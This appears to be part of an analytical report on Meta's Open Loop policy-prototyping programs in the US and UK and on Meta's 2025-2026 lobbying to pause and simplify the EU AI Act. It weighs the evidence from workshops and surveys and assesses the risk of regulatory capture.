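While Meta was making these arguments, Open Loop was testing voluntary guidance in the United States and Britain. The US program began in November 2023 in partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. It tested the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released that January to help organizations find and manage the risks of their AI systems. NIST later added a companion for generative AI, the Generative AI Profile, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024).

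Forty companies took part in the first phase, from January to April 2024, according to Open Loop's *Generative AI Risk Management*. Participants in the program ranged from startups to multinationals and included companies that sell AI risk services. The first phase covered red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the risks of AI-generated content. An expert group also contributed, and its members included the nonprofit LGBT Tech, according to Ithier's *LGBT Tech's Role in the Open Loop US Program* (2024).

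In the second phase, companies studied the draft of the Generative AI Profile and started to put it into practice. They wanted NIST to define who does what in the AI supply chain, and international standards flexible enough to account for how companies use AI. One would expect almost any company to ask for flexibility, but the request for clear roles is more informative because companies had said much the same about the EU's draft in 2022.

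The program was also consistent with Meta's advocacy. In March 2024, during the first phase, Meta urged the US government to build on NIST's work and develop common ways to measure risk. Open Loop gave NIST practical feedback on a framework that Meta already supported. The companies' suggestions could therefore improve the framework, but they provide little evidence on whether voluntary guidance is enough.

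### The UK program

The UK program came closer to Meta's case for open models. It began in September 2024, again with Accenture, and examined the AI principles of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. The six principles are access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. The CMA wrote them because it feared that a few companies would control the market for foundation models, its term for general-purpose models. Meta was one of the companies it had in mind. The CMA had found over 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, according to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models*.

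Fourteen organizations took part, including banks, health companies and North Yorkshire Council. Most built applications or adapted existing models. Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025) describes a 20-question survey, hour-long interviews, meetings with experts, and a roundtable with CMA officials at the Royal Society in London. It acknowledges that the sample was small and that participants might have described their own practices too favorably.

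At the start of the test, 36 percent of participants knew little or nothing about the principles. Most found most of the principles clear, but only two organizations (14 percent) thought they could act on the one about access, and only four on the one about fair dealing. Participants did not know how much access or transparency would be enough, or which companies each principle applied to. Many wanted enforcement as well as better guidance, especially on transparency and on making services work together, although they worried about the cost to small companies.

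The survey also asked participants to compare open and closed models, with average scores from 1 to 5:

| Subject | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Help with transparency and accountability | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Diversity of models | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Ease of development | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Security and data privacy | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Difficulty of staffing and integration | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Open models did better on everything except the last row, where a higher score is worse. Participants said that adapting open models took scarce skills and that they were unsure who was legally responsible for the results. The gap on transparency is large, but the gap on security is so small that, if all 14 answered, one or two people choosing the next number up would account for it.

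Only one of the 14 had any experience with fully open models. Others may still have used a model like Llama, because the survey had a separate category for downloadable models and participants disagreed about what "open" meant. This makes it hard to know what the scores refer to, or how far they reflect experience rather than reputation.

Open Loop nevertheless recommended that the CMA encourage companies to adopt open-source models and that future AI laws support them. It also asked the regulator to review partnerships faster and explain its concerns about them. The evidence supports Open Loop's narrower recommendation that the authorities clarify who is responsible when a company builds on an open model.

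The CMA's own principles state that open-source models can make it easier for new companies to enter the market, so Meta did not invent the connection between open models and competition for this program. The principles also state that both open and closed models advance the technology. The expert group included both Amanda Brock of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, and Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos, the lead author on a 2023 paper about the dangers of releasing highly capable models.

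However, the program started from a conclusion. Open Loop introduces it by saying that competition in AI spreads the benefits, keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, and allows people to deploy models "more evenly and safely across society". A competition regulator would agree with most of that. The safety claim is the disputed one, because wider access also helps people who want to do harm. The published findings contain no test of misuse.

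The program did not really test the claim about competition either. That would have required evidence on whether open models lowered prices, brought in new developers or made it easier to switch suppliers. The organizers asked 14 users what they thought of the models, which is a reasonable way to learn what customers want. But it cannot show how open models affect the market, and it has little bearing on the CMA's specific worries. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* identified three main risks to competition, one of which was that large companies would use their hold on existing markets to steer people toward their own AI. Meta could do this even if it published the weights of every model it makes, by putting its own assistant in front of everyone who uses WhatsApp and Instagram.

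## The drive to pause and simplify the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 the debate over the AI Act had shifted from what the law should contain to how soon companies should have to obey it. Most of the high-risk duties were set to apply from August 2026, and the technical standards meant to explain them were late. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had written an influential report in 2024 that partly blamed regulation for Europe's weakness in technology. In September 2025 he called for a pause on the high-risk rules. By then the Commission was preparing the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the AI Act and several other digital laws.

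Open Loop held workshops on simplifying the AI Act from June to September 2025, and Meta sent the Commission its demands on 14 October. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November, and Open Loop published its workshop report after that. Meta wrote to the Commission again on 11 March 2026, and the EU adopted the AI part of the omnibus in June.

### The Sprints

Open Loop held its workshops, called Sprints, in Copenhagen, Brussels, Munich, Paris, Warsaw and The Hague. Open Loop's *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025) reports that more than 120 business leaders, lawyers, AI developers and governance experts attended. They described problems they had run into with the AI Act, the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind Europe's cookie banners. They then grouped the problems and proposed solutions, from quick technical fixes to long-term reforms.

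Nobody tested a rule on a product. The organizers also asked how to simplify the rules without asking whether they needed simplifying, so participants would probably favor reform however good the law was.

The workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This helps company lawyers speak frankly about compliance problems, but it also prevents readers from checking whether a complaint came from a startup, a law firm or a large platform. For the 2022 forum, by contrast, Andrade and Zarra named many of the companies they quoted and published the number of answers to each question.

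Open Loop drew three messages from the Sprints:

- Europe's problems form a "Regulatory Iceberg" with three layers: laws that don't fit together, fragmented oversight, and a regulatory culture that inhibits innovation. Reform has to address all three at once.
- The Digital Omnibus is necessary but not enough, partly because the GDPR and the AI Act conflict.
- Europe needs a "paradigm shift" from reactive, "zero-risk" enforcement to a culture in which regulators learn and cooperate with companies and researchers.

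The Sprints are decent evidence that the laws conflict, because people who have to apply both the GDPR and the AI Act are well placed to notice conflicts. They are much weaker evidence about regulatory culture. Showing that regulators tolerate no risk would require examining what regulators decided and why, as well as asking the people who deal with them.

### What Meta asked for in October

Meta (2025) asked the Commission to pause the whole Act, not just the high-risk rules, while lawmakers reformed it. The company wanted them to delete Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, and to narrow the high-risk rules. It also wanted fewer national authorities and an explicit innovation mandate for every digital regulator.

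Meta opposed Chapter V, arguing that risk comes from how people use a model, so the law should regulate uses, as the 2021 draft had done. It called the training-compute threshold a poor measure of danger, because a huge model trained only to translate might be harmless while a small one trained for influence operations could be dangerous. Meta also objected that the Act demands standardized evaluations before any standard exists, and that lawmakers added the chapter after the Commission had finished its impact assessment, without estimating the costs.

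The point about the impact assessment is fair, and compute is a crude measure. But these are reasons to assess the costs and change the threshold, whereas Meta insisted that no targeted reform would be enough. Deleting Chapter V would also remove the duty to inform companies that build on a model. Participants in the 2022 forum had struggled with how to document a pre-trained model that someone else had made. Without the chapter, makers of high-risk systems could still rely on the written agreements that the Act requires from their suppliers, but other companies would get only the information that the developer chose to share.

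Meta wanted every duty on high-risk systems to pass a proportionality test that also took economic interests into account. It wanted narrower categories for biometrics and employment, and worried that the Act might cover translation software, scheduling assistants and the grammar checkers that job applicants use. That danger is probably small, because Article 6 already exempts many systems that don't materially influence a decision. Meta's proposed exclusion also lists "matching solutions" as tools that play no part in decisions. But software that matches people to jobs can determine who gets considered, which is close to the hiring scenario that the 2022 participants discussed.

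### The March response

Meta (2026) went further in its 44-page response to the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's review of how well EU digital laws work together. It called for a moratorium on all new digital legislation, the repeal of two existing rules for every new one, and automatic expiry dates for major laws. It dismissed the omnibus as far too modest and again asked for a full pause of the AI Act. It used milder wording on Chapter V, which it now asked lawmakers to "reconsider".

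Meta had also expanded its request about innovation. In October it wanted innovation among regulators' core objectives. By March it wanted a binding "innovation and growth duty", and for data protection authorities to report annually on how they had helped innovation. It cited a 2015 British law that requires regulators to consider economic growth, and EU telecoms law, which requires regulators to promote investment and innovation. In November 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that telecoms regulators must consider all their duties, with no order of priority.

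These examples show that such duties can work alongside consumer protection, but they leave open whether the idea suits data protection authorities, which enforce a fundamental right rather than manage a market. The British duty is also weaker than it sounds, since it only requires regulators to "have regard to the desirability" of growth. A duty strong enough to change regulators' decisions would sometimes reduce privacy protection, though Meta denied that its proposal would weaken fundamental rights.

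Meta supported its case with eight examples of EU rules holding back its own products. It blamed privacy, competition or advertising law for most of them, and general regulatory uncertainty for the delays to its AI assistant and AI glasses. It did not name the AI Act in any of them. Most of the Act's high-risk duties had not yet started, so this doesn't show that the Act would cost little to follow. But the direct experience that Meta presented as a basis for its response mostly concerned other laws.

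### Shared language, different demands

The table compares Open Loop's three messages with Meta's two submissions.

| Subject | Open Loop's messages | Meta's submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Move away from "zero-risk" enforcement | October: a "zero-risk mentality" in applying the GDPR |
| Scale of reform | A "paradigm shift" in governance and cooperation | March: a "paradigm shift" in how the EU regulates |
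| Digital Omnibus | Necessary but insufficient | October: an encouraging first step; March: far short of what Europe needs |
| Fragmented oversight | More cooperation between regulators, companies and researchers | Fewer regulators and central interpretation of the law |
| AI Act | Resolve its conflicts with the GDPR | Pause it, remove or reconsider Chapter V, and narrow the high-risk rules |
| Innovation | A culture of learning | A legal duty on regulators |

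Open Loop and Meta describe almost the same problem but propose different solutions. Open Loop's messages do not include a pause, the deletion of Chapter V or an innovation duty. Meta also put much less faith in cooperation between regulators. In October it argued that new ways for them to work together would never solve the basic problem of having too many regulators.

The shared phrases don't show that one text influenced the other. Meta complained of a zero-risk mentality after the Sprints had ended but before Open Loop published its report, so either could have taken the phrase from the other, or both could have picked it up elsewhere. Similar language was common at the time. In July, while the Sprints were still going on, *Europe’s TechReg Paradox* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2025) criticized Europe's "risk-averse regulatory culture". In October, CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European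 Commission’s Digital Simplification Efforts* (2025) called for a "fundamental shift in institutional culture". CCIA is a trade association and Meta is a member, so it is not fully independent of Meta.

The Martens Centre's *The Politics of Simplifying an Elephant* (2026) reports that nineteen heads of state or government urged simplification in a letter to the president of the European Council on 20 October 2025. Ireland signed later, as Meta noted in March. Meta also cited an appeal by more than 60 companies, including Airbus and ASML, for more proportionate regulation. These appeals show support for simplification, but not necessarily for deleting Chapter V. The Martens Centre also notes concerns that the omnibus laws may weaken EU regulation.

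### What the AI omnibus changed

Lawmakers moved the AI part ahead of the rest because the August 2026 deadline was so close. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to ComplexDiscovery. Member state governments gave final approval on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the main changes:

- The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products from 2 August 2028.
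- A new ban, due to apply from December 2026, covers AI that creates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- Companies get a grace period until 2 December 2026 to introduce technical means of identifying AI-generated content. The Commission had proposed a longer one.
- Countries have until 2 August 2027 to set up their regulatory sandboxes.
- Machinery is exempt from direct application of the Act. For products such as medical devices and toys, the Commission can limit the Act where another law has similar requirements.
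- The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, apart from exceptions such as law enforcement and border control.

Meta therefore got a 16-month delay for most high-risk duties, but not the general pause it requested. DLA Piper, a law firm, stresses that the law neither suspends the Act nor deregulates AI wholesale, and that the rules on general-purpose models remain. The Council's summary lists no innovation duty and no narrower categories for biometrics or hiring, and the new ban made the Act stricter.

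The change to supervision may help Meta more than it appears to. Meta's assistant runs on Meta's own models, so the AI Office can supervise it in most areas. This is close to the single enforcer Meta wanted, though only for systems that run on their provider's own models. Most other companies build on someone else's model, so they still have to deal with many national authorities.

The proposals on data, privacy and cybersecurity were still going through the legislative process after the June vote, according to DLA Piper. Meta's requests on personal data and cookies belong to that part of the omnibus.

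### Were the high-risk rules clear?

In October 2025 Meta described Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems, as broad and ambiguous. Yet in 2022, most participants in Open Loop's forum had found the selected draft provisions clear and feasible. The forum covered all of those articles except Article 12 on record-keeping and Article 15 on accuracy and security. The difference has several possible explanations.

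One argument is that the text had changed. This is strongest for Article 10, where lawmakers replaced a clear but impossible demand for complete and error-free data with a vaguer best-effort standard. In Article 9, by contrast, lawmakers specified more precisely which risks companies have to consider. The argument is hard to assess further because Meta did not identify the words it found ambiguous in any of these articles.

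Missing standards are a better explanation. The Act states its requirements in general terms and relies on European standards bodies for the technical detail. Without that detail, a company can understand what "human oversight" means and still not know whether its arrangements would satisfy a regulator. In 2022 a company could reasonably assume that the standards would arrive in time. By October 2025 the deadline was ten months away, and Meta pointed out that they would not be ready. Governments were also concerned, and the Council's text gave delayed standards as one reason for amending the Act, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The lack of standards is a good reason to delay the duties, but it doesn't show that lawmakers needed to rewrite them.

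The respondents also differed. The 2022 forum consisted mostly of small organizations discussing a draft that nobody could yet enforce. Meta is a multinational with a large legal department and could face heavy fines, so it has reason to ask how a hostile regulator or court might read each sentence. The forum also gave some support to Meta's view, because participants who thought they understood the draft's rule on risks tended to overlook harm to people.

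Finally, Meta may have changed its strategy. Its 2023 recommendations assumed that the Act would go ahead. By 2025 Draghi and several governments were openly questioning the timetable, and a company that had always preferred lighter rules could ask for much more. But Meta would have had grounds to complain about the missing standards even without a change of strategy. And it had already emphasized the Act's faults in 2023, when its post left out the forum's favorable overall finding.

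The missing standards probably explain much of the complaint about the high-risk rules, and the political opening probably explains the scale of Meta's demands. The documents and the forum are not enough to confirm either explanation. A better test would have been to ask similar companies the 2022 questions again, using the adopted text and asking separately about the law and the missing standards. More than 120 people with relevant experience took part in the Sprints, but they were asked different questions.

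### What Meta cites

Neither submission mentions Open Loop. The Sprint report did not exist yet in October, but the program's five reports on the draft Act had been public for more than two years. Some of their findings would have helped Meta, such as the confusion over who counts as a provider and the uncertainty about how much documentation is enough. Others would have been awkward, above all the finding on clarity. Meta may have left the reports out for that reason, because they dealt with an old draft, or because nobody thought of them.

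The omission in March is more surprising, because the Sprint report was available by then and supported Meta's general diagnosis. Meta's response also had a section on impact assessments and the evidence behind new laws. There, Meta complained that the Commission often treats consultation as a formality, and asked it to treat the people affected by a law as partners in gathering evidence. Meta also wanted officials to update their impact assessments whenever lawmakers made major amendments. Policy prototyping, which Meta had funded since 2020, would fit well into such a process.

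One possible reason is that outside evidence carries more weight than a company's own. In March Meta presented its argument as resting on "authoritative third-party sources", including Draghi, the OECD and the European Central Bank, and citing a Meta program would not have supported that description. But the response twice cites a 2024 study that Meta paid for, by the consulting firm Analysys Mason, once for the claim that 61 percent of the barriers to cross-border trade identified in 2002 still existed in 2020. The response's footnotes name only the consultancy. The figure may be correct, but officials checking the sources should have been able to see who funded the study.

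Meta also overstated some of the independent evidence. It cited a finding that founders who consider Europe's rules restrictive are more likely to move abroad, and called this a direct causal link. The finding is a correlation, and founders who already want to leave may be more inclined to complain about the rules.

### Influence and capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how this could happen in American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten were concerned about industry's influence on academic research, and nine about its control of information.

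Parts of this fit Meta's conduct in Europe. Its two submissions are direct advocacy. The Sprints could shape the agenda, because they started from the premise that the rules needed simplifying and their results were presented as the view of 120 experts. The Analysys Mason footnotes are a small example of a company funding research and then citing it without disclosing the connection.

Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), distinguish influence from capture, which requires evidence that the industry's own efforts moved regulation away from the public interest. The AI omnibus is a doubtful case. The delay helped companies, and people whom automated systems reject for a job or a loan will wait longer for protection, though duties that nobody yet knew how to meet might not have protected them well. Governments also had their own reasons for acting, and Meta didn't get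 its largest demands. None of this shows how much Meta contributed to the delay, or whether Open Loop contributed at all.

There is also a good case for letting companies take part. Regulators can't easily find out on their own how developers assemble training data, or what a small company knows about a model it bought. In the draft, for example, lawmakers demanded error-free data, a technical rule that engineers cannot follow. Wei and colleagues accept that industry has an important role in policymaking. Their remedies include more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, and stronger transparency rules.

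Transparency matters more for the Sprints than for Meta's submissions. Officials know whose interests a letter from Meta serves and can discount it accordingly. When they read an unattributed workshop finding, they know who paid for the event but not who made the complaint or what that person stood to gain.
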